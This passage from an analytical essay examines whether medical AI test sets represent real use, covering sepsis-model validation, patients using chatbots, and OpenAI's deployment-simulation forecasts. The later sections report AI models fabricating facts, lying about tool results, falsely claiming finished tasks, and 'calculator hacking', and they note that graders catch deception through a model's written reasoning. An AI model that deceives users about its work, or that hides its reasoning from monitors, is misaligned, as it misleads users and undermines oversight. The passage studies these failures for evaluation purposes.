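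The spectrum effect probably explains part of the variation. Patients who arrive with sepsis are easier to identify than those who develop it on a ward, and sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of cases at Emory but only 39% at Michigan. The model gives no reliable score during the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity from 60% to 42%.

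As of August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### The dispute over external validation

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that nobody should describe a model as "externally valid", because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. A study at one site in one period is "only a snapshot". They want much more validation, but they want it to measure how much performance varies rather than certify a model as valid.

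For this they recommend looking at many sites. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 will die in hospital. Across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, its pooled AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in a new group, was 0.63 to 0.87. Unlike a confidence interval for the average, a prediction interval includes the real differences between sites, which adding patients at the same sites can't reduce.

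The same calculation is possible for Epic's second model. With results from k sites, a mean m and a standard deviation s, the interval for a new site is roughly

m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

where t is a multiplier that is larger when there are few sites. The four AUCs in the table have a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.046, and t is 3.18. The interval therefore runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1, even though the margin of error within each health system is only about 0.01. (The four systems were not a random draw, so this is only a rough guide.) For the purpose of predicting a fifth health system, the sample size is much closer to four than to 227,091. With 20 sites and the same spread, the interval would still be about 0.10 either side of the mean.

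Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) draw a more radical conclusion in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and a good result on them does little to show how the model will perform at the hospital about to install it. Many models also use information that depends on how a hospital runs, such as when staff order tests. Youssef and colleagues would therefore question how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

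They would have each hospital test the model on its own past records, then run it in silent mode, where clinicians don't see its predictions. The hospital would compare the predictions with what happened, tune the model, switch it on and repeat the test at intervals. This would also let the hospital study how its staff respond to the alerts, which it can't learn from other hospitals' data.

Others still want evidence from several sites before a tool is widely used. *From bedside to bench* (2026) accepts that no tool is ever fully validated but calls external validation essential for any tool that people will use outside the place that developed it. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (2026) says that local tests over time may be enough for a tool that only one hospital uses, but that tests across institutions become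 more important if other hospitals will use it too.

The argument for requiring such evidence before sale is that a regulator has to decide before most eventual users have any data. If local testing were the only check, hundreds of hospitals might each have to discover the same flaw, and some wouldn't test at all. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. A local test can also make a model that relies on a shortcut look accurate. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia, and a neural network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. A model that used scanner differences to predict pneumonia might do well in that hospital's tests until the hospital bought new equipment.

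Youssef and colleagues argue convincingly that external validation is insufficient, but that doesn't make it unnecessary. Van Calster and colleagues recommend studies across many sites, followed by a local study at each hospital before it starts using the model. The results for the second version of Epic's model support this approach, since evidence from several sites accurately reflected the model's general quality and only local data could set the threshold.

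### Cost and small hospitals

Local validation needs people who can extract the records, decide which patients had the disease and repeat the work whenever the model or the hospital changes. The four health systems that tested Epic's second model included large academic centres with their own researchers. A rural hospital may have nobody to do this work, and any money it spends on checking software can't be spent on nurses.

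Small hospitals also have too few cases for a reliable validation study. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such a study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. A hospital that sees 3,000 patients a year, 2% of whom develop sepsis, would have 60 cases a year and need 20 to 40 months to reach that number. After one year, a measured sensitivity of 60% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. For a rarer disease, the hospital might not see enough cases before the next software update.

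Youssef and colleagues reply that even a small amount of local data can be valuable for adapting a model. That may be true, but a sample too small to reveal a serious failure can't provide much reassurance. Small hospitals could pool their records to share the cost and get a larger sample, but each would then rely partly on other hospitals' patients, as in external validation, although the hospitals would be better chosen.

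A tool already in use is also harder to test because its alerts can affect the outcomes it is meant to predict. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, the prediction is more likely to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their figures, although sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing alerts to staff, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Alerts can also make a tool look worse than it is, because a useful prediction looks like a false alarm when the warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event.

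### A place and a period

A model's risk estimates can become less accurate even while it still ranks patients well. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, when the true figure was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6% when the true figure was 2.8%, because surgery had improved and surgeons were operating on different patients. The AUC, which measures ranking, showed no steady decline, so anyone monitoring it alone would have missed the growing error.

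Imaging models can also perform worse on later data. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability of a deep learning model*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on a dataset that ended in February 2021 and 0.67 on another from the same institution that continued until January 2022. The two periods overlapped, so time may not fully explain the difference.

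The FDA has acknowledged the problem but has not yet decided what to do about it. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), open until 1 December 2025, the agency observed that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks. It wrote that these may supply a baseline, but "they are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked what people measure after release, what should trigger a closer look, and what barriers they had met. The request was explicitly not guidance and created no duty to monitor devices.

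Even for a tool with one task, a test set represents a particular place and period, and both should be reported with the result. For example, Epic's second model had an AUC of 0.90 at the Emory hospitals in August and September 2024.

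## What changes when a model can be used for almost anything?

IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, satisfied all five assumptions behind the regulators' criterion, but a chatbot that takes almost any request from almost anyone satisfies hardly any of them. The chatbot's average error, R = Σ P(x) · L(x), is hard to define because nobody can list all the cases x, determine their frequencies P(x), or decide what counts as a failure, L(x), in every case.

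### The five assumptions, applied to a chatbot

IDx-DR had one task, but patients use chatbots for many. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) reports from workshops on patient safety that patients ask chatbots about symptoms and use them to prepare for appointments, write complaints and criticise treatment plans. Each use needs its own test, and one conversation may include several uses. Someone who pastes in a blood result and asks what haemoglobin is wants information. A few messages later, the same person may ask whether to stop taking iron tablets, and any useful answer is medical advice. Nobody at the company decided to add that function, and a test made of separate questions would miss the change from information to advice.

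A general-purpose model accepts free text on almost any subject, and the details that matter change with every request. Its developers therefore can't list the main kinds of variation, as IDx-DR's could for retinal photographs, and testers can't deliberately vary a detail that nobody has thought of. The number of possible inputs isn't the main difficulty, since the number of possible retinal photographs is also astronomical. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote a case that opens with a misspelled message about vomiting and possible food poisoning. The decisive fact, that the patient has diabetes and skipped an insulin injection, emerges only later. In another of their cases, a patient suspects a pulled leg muscle, but a long journey and hormonal contraception point to a possible blood clot.

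No one can count a general-purpose model's uses the way health surveys count adults with diabetes. Pollsters can estimate how many people use chatbots. For example, *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used one for health information in the past year. But a representative test set has to match how often people ask different questions, which depends partly on how good they think the model is.

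Suppose the maker of the invented health assistant halves its error rate on emergencies, from 30% to 15%, and changes nothing else. On the old mix of questions, the average error falls from 2.55% to 2.40%. Then word spreads that the assistant is good in a crisis, and emergencies grow from 1% to 5% of its questions while routine ones shrink to 86%. The average error rises to 2.92%, and the assistant mishandles 750 emergencies per 100,000 questions, up from 300 before the update. P(x) has become P(x | M), the frequency of a case given the model M, so a test set drawn before the update describes the users of the old version. Whether users are worse off depends on what they would have done without the assistant, which the test set can't show either.

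Many outputs, such as a letter of complaint, also lack a right answer that experts can establish in advance. Scoring can be difficult even in triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care), where doctors can agree on many cases. In one test that *CARE-Bench* cites, the consumer product ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a partial replication with five leading models, in which changing only the required answer format could move a model from 0% to 100% on a single case. Part of the difficulty is that a grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure, has to assign free prose to a category. For example, "Go to hospital tonight if it gets any worse" could reasonably count as emergency advice or as advice to wait.

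Graders may also want different things. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and patients both judged a chatbot that helps people prepare for appointments, and their ratings were not significantly correlated. A company could therefore calculate one average error from the clinicians' ratings and another from the patients', and both would be valid.

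The last assumption was that people use the version that passed the test. Hua and colleagues ran one of their experiments on OpenAI's "chat-latest" model, and they warn that the name doesn't identify a fixed model. This assumption is the easiest to make true again, because a company can often specify a dated version until the supplier withdraws it.

### A museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest case that no test can represent a general ability. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, another for things that can tickle you, and a last door, labelled "Everything Else", that opens onto the street.

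Raji and colleagues' two main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers treated high scores on these benchmarks, or standard tests, as progress towards general vision and language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that if the tests measured such abilities, their makers would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of what the ability consists of. GLUE's makers instead collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing, which left eight or nine tasks. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. A version built from Hindi searches would have contained quite different pictures of weddings and spices.

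A high score shows that a model is good at the tasks somebody happened to include. Adding more tasks doesn't help, because the test still covers only what somebody chose. Even so, in 2021 Microsoft called one model's result on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI". *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) argued that the mismatch between scores and claims had grown worse since Raji and colleagues wrote about it.

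A sample can support conclusions about a much larger population. The IDx-DR trial, for example, enrolled 900 people and supports conclusions about far more. The fact that a test is finite and the possible uses are not is therefore not enough to show that the test can't be representative. But sampling theory requires a defined population and a known chance of selection. Nobody can draw a random sample from "language understanding" because nobody has defined what belongs to it or how often each part occurs.

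Some arithmetic shows how much the "Everything Else" door matters. Suppose a test covers a share 1 − u of real use and measures an average error of R₁ there. With no information about the remaining share u, the overall error could be anywhere in the range

(1 − u) · R₁ ≤ R ≤ (1 − u) · R₁ + u

If the test behind the health assistant's 2.55% error rate covers 90% of what people ask, the overall error rate is between 2.3% and 12.3%. A million more test questions of the same kinds would make the estimate of R₁ more precise but leave the range about ten points wide. To narrow it, the tester must either sample the missing uses or stop the product from accepting them. The tester often also doesn't know u, the share of uses the test misses.

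Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for "concrete, well-scoped and contextualized tasks" and study broader behaviour in other ways, including audits and adversarial tests. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) is just as sceptical about measuring general intelligence, but accepts benchmarks where the task in the benchmark is the goal, such as reading X-rays. The argument rules out a test meant to measure medical ability in general. A tester could still check whether a given assistant, answering adults who contact one clinic in English, sends people with stroke symptoms to hospital, because that use has a population the tester can find.

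### Restricting the product, and what it costs

A company can try to restore a defined population for its test set to represent by limiting what the product does. The MHRA has explored this through its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test existing rules on real products. On 5 February 2026 it held a workshop on intended purpose, with delegates from industry, the health service, universities and patient groups. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the delegates' views, which are not MHRA policy.

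TORTUS, one of the products discussed, listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes and letters. Its use is narrow enough that a test set can come much closer to representing it than one could for an open chatbot.

| Assumption | Open chatbot | Product that writes consultation notes |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Any request, and several in one conversation | Notes and letters, provided that the model adds no advice of its own |
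| Bounded input | Anything a person can type or upload | Speech between a clinician and a patient |
| Countable population | Users and questions change with the model | Consultations at the clinics that use the product |
| Right answer | Depends on the request and the grader | A reviewer can compare the note with what people said |
| Same version | The supplier may change the model at any time | The same risk, if another company supplies the model |

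The proviso in the first row proved important. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), about 39% of the notes that TORTUS produced in real use without active safeguards showed signs of going beyond its purpose, for example by straying from documentation into decision support. With the safeguards on, the figure was 20%. A retinal camera can take a bad photograph but can't recommend drugs, whereas a language model keeps most of its general abilities inside a narrow product. The company therefore has to test whether the product stays within its purpose as well as whether the notes are accurate.

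Testing the restriction raises the same question of representativeness. TORTUS had two safeguards. One removed invented content, and it worked both in virtual tests and in real use. The other blocked attempts to manipulate the model through its input. It greatly reduced out-of-scope output in the virtual tests, where the simulated users were attackers, but had no significant effect in real use, because the clinicians weren't trying to manipulate the model.

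Numan, a digital health company, had the opposite worry. Its AI coach, Nu, is a wellness product outside medical device regulation, and the company wanted to know whether explaining a customer's blood results would change that. Delegates thought Nu might cross the boundary when it began to interpret personal data to manage or diagnose a condition. The MHRA adds that several low-risk features can together work like a medical device. Nu's memory of past conversations was one such feature. An assistant that remembers months of symptoms to make its replies more personal is also, in effect, monitoring a patient, even though its stated purpose has not changed.

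The delegates had trouble using wording to identify medical advice. They were inclined to treat "You have this disease" as medical advice and "You may have this disease" as leaving the decision to the user. This distinction is a weak basis for defining a population, since a frightened person may act on either sentence. The delegates had a better reason to reject disclaimers, which don't stop a model from giving medical advice. They wanted technical limits instead, such as confining answers to predefined uses or disabling diagnostic output.

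The delegates recognised that such limits may lead people who find a regulated product unhelpful to turn to an unrestricted chatbot. In an invented example, a strict product mishandles 1% of medical questions but drives away half of its potential users, who go to a general chatbot that mishandles 4%. The error rate across everybody is 2.5%. A looser product that mishandles 2% but keeps 90% of potential users gives an overall rate of 2.2%. The strict product has half the looser product's error rate on a test that represents its own users, but it results in a higher error rate for the public as a whole.

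The workshop produced no estimate of how many people would leave, so this remains a worry. The alternative is readily available. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The delegates proposed that unregulated language models should stop giving medical advice. But to comply, a company would have to separate advice from information, a distinction the delegates had struggled to make.

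Restricting a product to one purpose doesn't always make it less attractive. The chatbot that Tan and colleagues tested only prepares people for medical appointments. It follows a structured routine, gathering their medical background, explaining what to expect and helping them put their questions in order. In a randomised study of 802 people in the United States, it did significantly better than the control on both the clinicians' ratings and the participants' own. Researchers can also define and recruit a population of people preparing for an appointment.

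### A person with a model

Even when a model's intended use is stated, it isn't obvious what a tester should sample. The natural unit is the prompt, the text a user sends to the model. A randomised study led by Andrew Bean at the Oxford Internet Institute, published in February 2026, suggests that prompts written by experts can give badly misleading results.

The researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, covering ten conditions from the common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to an emergency department. They randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they normally would, which was usually a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the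 models.

| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | more than 56% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | about 44% |

These figures come from Hua and colleagues and from Science News, which also reports that people without a chatbot identified the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than those with one. The chatbot users did no better than the others at choosing what action to take.

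The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people often didn't know what information to give the model, that small differences in wording produced very different answers, and that the replies mixed good and bad advice that users found hard to separate. Two participants given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and the model correctly advised immediate medical help. The other called the headache "terrible", and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis.

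The test of the models alone was perfectly good as a test of medical knowledge. It failed as a forecast because its prompts contained the whole case, neatly organised, whereas people supply the facts gradually and leave some of them out. A better formula would average over people as well as conditions:

R = Σ P(h, s) · E[L | h, s, M]

where h is a person, s is that person's situation, and E[L | h, s, M] is the expected loss once the person has finished talking to model M and decided what to do. The user's questions are now part of the outcome. They are no longer a fixed input that a tester can write down beforehand and reuse on the next model.

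This makes the sample smaller than it looks. Messages from one person resemble each other, so n people who each send m messages provide about as much information as

n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · c)

independent messages, where c is the correlation between the outcomes of two messages from the same person. With 100 people, 20 messages each and a correlation of 0.3, the 2,000 messages are worth about 300.

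The Oxford study's participants were acting out someone else's illness, so they aren't a perfect sample of real use. A person with a real headache can notice new symptoms and has more reason to keep asking questions, though pain and fear might also make the conversation worse. These limits affect how far the 34.5% applies to actual patients, but they matter less for the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, since both groups worked from the same scenarios.

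The study's models date from late 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. But one of its researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Better medical knowledge could have helped little with the diagnoses, since the old models already identified 95% of the conditions. A newer model might still do better by asking the right questions.

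In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that begin with a vague complaint. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medication. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgency first, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice. This was a small demonstration with scripted patients and one run per combination. It can't show how often real users are harmed, and some early advice may be harmless. It does suggest that part of the Oxford problem persists in later models, and that the instructions given to a model can change it.

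A direct replication would compare newer models on their own with lay people using them. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a completed trial, but only of lay people, some using an AI chatbot and others a conventional internet search.

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model to play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 such simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than real users, and more capable models did not necessarily imitate people more faithfully. Simulated users may still be useful for finding faults cheaply, but an average error calculated from them applies only to simulated users until someone has checked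 it against real people.

### What a test of the model alone can support

If results depend so heavily on the user and the instructions, a score for the model alone can support only limited claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, turn this into a general argument. ("Alignment" here means, roughly, that a system behaves as the people who rely on it need it to.) They write the behaviour of a product as

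B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is everything the company builds around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and C is the context, including the users and whoever supervises them.

They imagine two hospital products that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The products behave differently, but any test of the model alone must give them the same score, so it can't show which product is safer.

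The logic is hard to dispute, and it would be familiar to device regulators, who already judge the finished device. One objection is that S and C make only small or predictable differences. If a given set of instructions improved every model by the same amount, a tester could measure models and instructions separately and add the results. Ten models and ten sets of instructions would then require 19 tests instead of 100.

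Vishwarupe and colleagues have some evidence against this. They collected 180 transcripts from three models under four sets of instructions and had them scored from 0 to 2 for how well the output helped a user check it. An instruction to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot. With only 15 transcripts for each combination, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between Claude's rise to the maximum and GPT-4o's lack of change is hard to attribute to chance. A company that had tested its instructions on Claude and then switched to GPT-4o would have lost the benefit, even if it had changed nothing else in its product.

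They also had two outside coders rate 16 existing benchmarks on eight aspects of interaction, again from 0 to 2. The coders agreed closely (a kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). None of the benchmarks measured whether an output helps the user verify it. Only one measured the user's control over how the model reaches an answer, and it received a 1. Four benchmarks measured interaction in some depth, but each covered a different part of it.

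A tester can sample real use faithfully and still leave the interaction out of the grading. WildBench draws its questions from more than a million real conversations between users and chatbots, but it scored 0 on most aspects of interaction because it grades a single reply to each question.

The audit has limits. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose the benchmarks for their relevance to the argument, and drew the eight aspects from research on how people work with computers, some of it their own. They accept that another research tradition would have produced a different list. Such an audit can show that nobody measures a property, but not that products lack it.

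Tests of the model alone are still useful, though bad results are more informative than good ones. A model that can't recognise a stroke from a complete description is unlikely to recognise one from a partial description typed by a worried relative. A good score removes that concern but not the others. Vishwarupe and colleagues would keep such tests but have developers report them separately from evidence about interaction, and state which versions of the product that evidence covers. To make models comparable, they suggest running each one with the same fixed set of instructions.

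*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes changing the quantity measured to a system's utility, defined as the difference between what a person can do with the system and what the same person can do without it, or could do before. The paper supports this with 28 cases in which good test results did not lead to useful products. The cases illustrate how such failures happen but not how often, because Mondal and Bhardwaj went looking for failures. Some of the products, such as Epic's sepsis model, were also not generative AI.

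Their definition gives a very different reading of the Oxford study. By the usual measure, the chatbots were right about 95% of the time. Relative to what people managed with a search engine or their own judgement, the chatbots contributed about minus five percentage points to identifying the condition.

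## Can a sample of past conversations represent future use?

A company whose chatbot is already in use can build a test from a random sample of its recorded conversations, a method called deployment sampling. Because these conversations form a population the company can count, it doesn't need a theory of "language understanding" or a list of the tasks that belong to it, both of which Raji and colleagues found missing from benchmarks. But the conversations took place in the past, with a different model.

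OpenAI has tried this on several GPT-5-series releases and compared the forecasts with what happened afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of the method deployment simulation.

### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose a company is about to replace an old model with a new one. Deployment simulation then has five steps.

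1. Researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. The part they keep is the prefix, and it may contain several earlier exchanges.

2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.

3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.

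4. For each kind of failure, the researchers fix the instructions for a grader, in this case another language model, and count how often it flags the new replies. That rate is the forecast.

5. If the company releases the model, the same grader examines real conversations with it, and the researchers compare the two rates.

If each case x is a prefix, the two rates are

forecast = Σ P(x | old model) · L(x)

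outcome = Σ P(x | new model) · L(x)

where L(x) is the new model's loss in both lines. Only the prefixes differ, so in principle the forecast is right if people bring the new model the same mix of conversations as they brought the old one.

The prefixes keep the vagueness and missing facts of real messages, which the Oxford study's scenarios lacked when researchers gave them directly to the models. They also contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. But each grade covers only one reply, regardless of whether the user then asked a better question or ignored good advice. The method therefore estimates how often replies are bad but doesn't measure their effects on users. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not meaningfully improve.

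They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or help with violence. The other nine were mostly misleading conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models.

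For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so they could not have fitted either set of forecasts to the results. Anyone deciding in March whether to release the model would have had only the 6 March forecasts.

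### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was to use OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, which consists of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The set covers only nine of the categories. The other was to assume that every failure would stay as common as it was under the previous model.

The simulation did best at predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Across three releases and nine shared categories, the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts did in 7 (54%).

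The extremism category accounts for part of that gap. None of the models failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so those prompts predicted no change at each release and counted as wrong three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. Before a release, a developer can't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, only which changes the simulation forecasts. In the published figures for these categories, it forecast a change of that size 12 times and got the direction right 10 times, which is still a useful record.

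Forecasting the rate itself was harder. Some of the results for GPT-5.4 show why.

| Kind of failure | Rate under the previous model | Simulation's forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

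(All rates are per 100,000 replies.)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecasts and outcomes across 60 combinations of category and release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7.

Those figures are good mostly because some failures are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4, the published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes. Using the previous model's rates as the forecast, which requires no simulation, gives a correlation of about 0.87 and a median error of about 1.5.

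The researchers' main registered test also found no overall advantage over the previous rates. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed count:

score = −[K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, K is the number of replies the grader flagged and N is the number it examined. A lower score is better. The simulation had the lower score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly higher average score. The p-value was 0.66, whereas a value below 0.05 would usually count as evidence of an advantage.

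Common failures influence this average most. The simulation's forecast for fabricated facts was less than half the true rate, and without that category the average would have favoured the simulation. The result was also sensitive to a clerical error. The researchers first recorded the previous rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and with the wrong figure the p-value was 0.20.

The simulation gave better rates than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

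The simulation was more accurate than the previous rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Forecasters might therefore do better to use the previous rate unless the simulation shows a large change. That rule would need testing on a new release, since it is based on these results.

### Two sources of error

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and in a retrospective trial the automated audit found it in simulated conversations. So the method can reveal a new kind of failure but still produce a very inaccurate estimate of how common it will be in a later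 model.

There are two possible explanations for a miss like this. Either people brought the new model different conversations, or the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on prefixes from its own conversations after release. The total error then splits into two factors:

outcome / forecast = (outcome / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / rate on old prefixes)

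The first factor isolates the effect of the environment, because the model and the source of the prefixes are the same in the simulation and in reality. The second isolates the effect of changes in what people ask. Suppose the simulated rate is 10 on old prefixes and 20 on new ones, and the true rate is 15. The change in conversations then contributes a factor of 2 and the environment a factor of 0.75. These partly cancel, so the total error is a factor of 1.5.

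For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live product. They have since fixed this.

This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't make people keep asking the same questions. However, the test covered only a few months, with old prefixes from December 2025 and January 2026 and new ones from March, and both models were chatbots in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

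A realistic environment is harder to build when the model can use tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. Rebuilding every outside system is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI addresses this by having a second language model simulate the tools.

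The researchers tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the tool simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them. Guessing would give 50%.

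OpenAI has since used the method before other releases. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor received 73. Both models worked from the same prefixes, so a flaw in the simulator that affects them equally shouldn't change which one looks better. But the sample included only tasks whose files and conversation OpenAI could recover. Tasks that depend on systems nobody can reconstruct may well go wrong in different ways.

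Removing personal information from conversations can also distort a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) attributes part of an apparent rise in fabricated facts to this step, which may have led the grader to flag replies wrongly. The card calls the method "still experimental" and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

### Who is missing from the sample

The main study drew its sample only from ChatGPT conversations with the series' "Thinking" models, by users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, and all use of the Enterprise version, the Codex coding tool and the API, which other companies use to build the model into their own products. They also left out all conversations with attached files because their software couldn't process them.

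For health questions, these omissions could matter a great deal. Someone with an embarrassing symptom may prefer a temporary chat. A photograph of a rash or a scanned blood result is an attachment. A clinic's own assistant, if it runs on an OpenAI model, probably uses the API. A larger sample of the same conversations would still contain none of these, as in Deming's point about pigs in towns.

Checking the forecast after release doesn't expose the gap, because the researchers collect the outcome data through the same filter. Suppose the sample covers 60% of the invented health assistant's use, with an error rate of 2.55%, and the other 40% has an error rate of 6%. The overall error rate is 3.9%, but a forecast of 2.55% would match the later measurement perfectly.

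The same grader also scores conversations before and after release. If it misses half of all failures, the forecast and the measured outcome will both be half the true rate, so they will agree. Williams and colleagues validated their graders beforehand, but they point out that detecting deception often depends on a model revealing its intentions in its written reasoning. A later model that reveals less could appear to have improved.

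The GPT-5.5 forecast also leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards. The company estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies would potentially break the harassment policy, and it expected the real figure to be lower because separate filters would catch some of them. A regulator who wants to know what reaches users needs a simulation of the whole product.

Meng's election example shows how much a small selection effect can matter in a sample this size. There would be no such effect if people chose temporary chats or refused data sharing for reasons unrelated to how well the model answers them. That seems unlikely for medical questions, though nobody can measure it from the included conversations alone. (Even within the frame, failures that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages are too rare for a sample of this size.)

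### How quickly the mix changes

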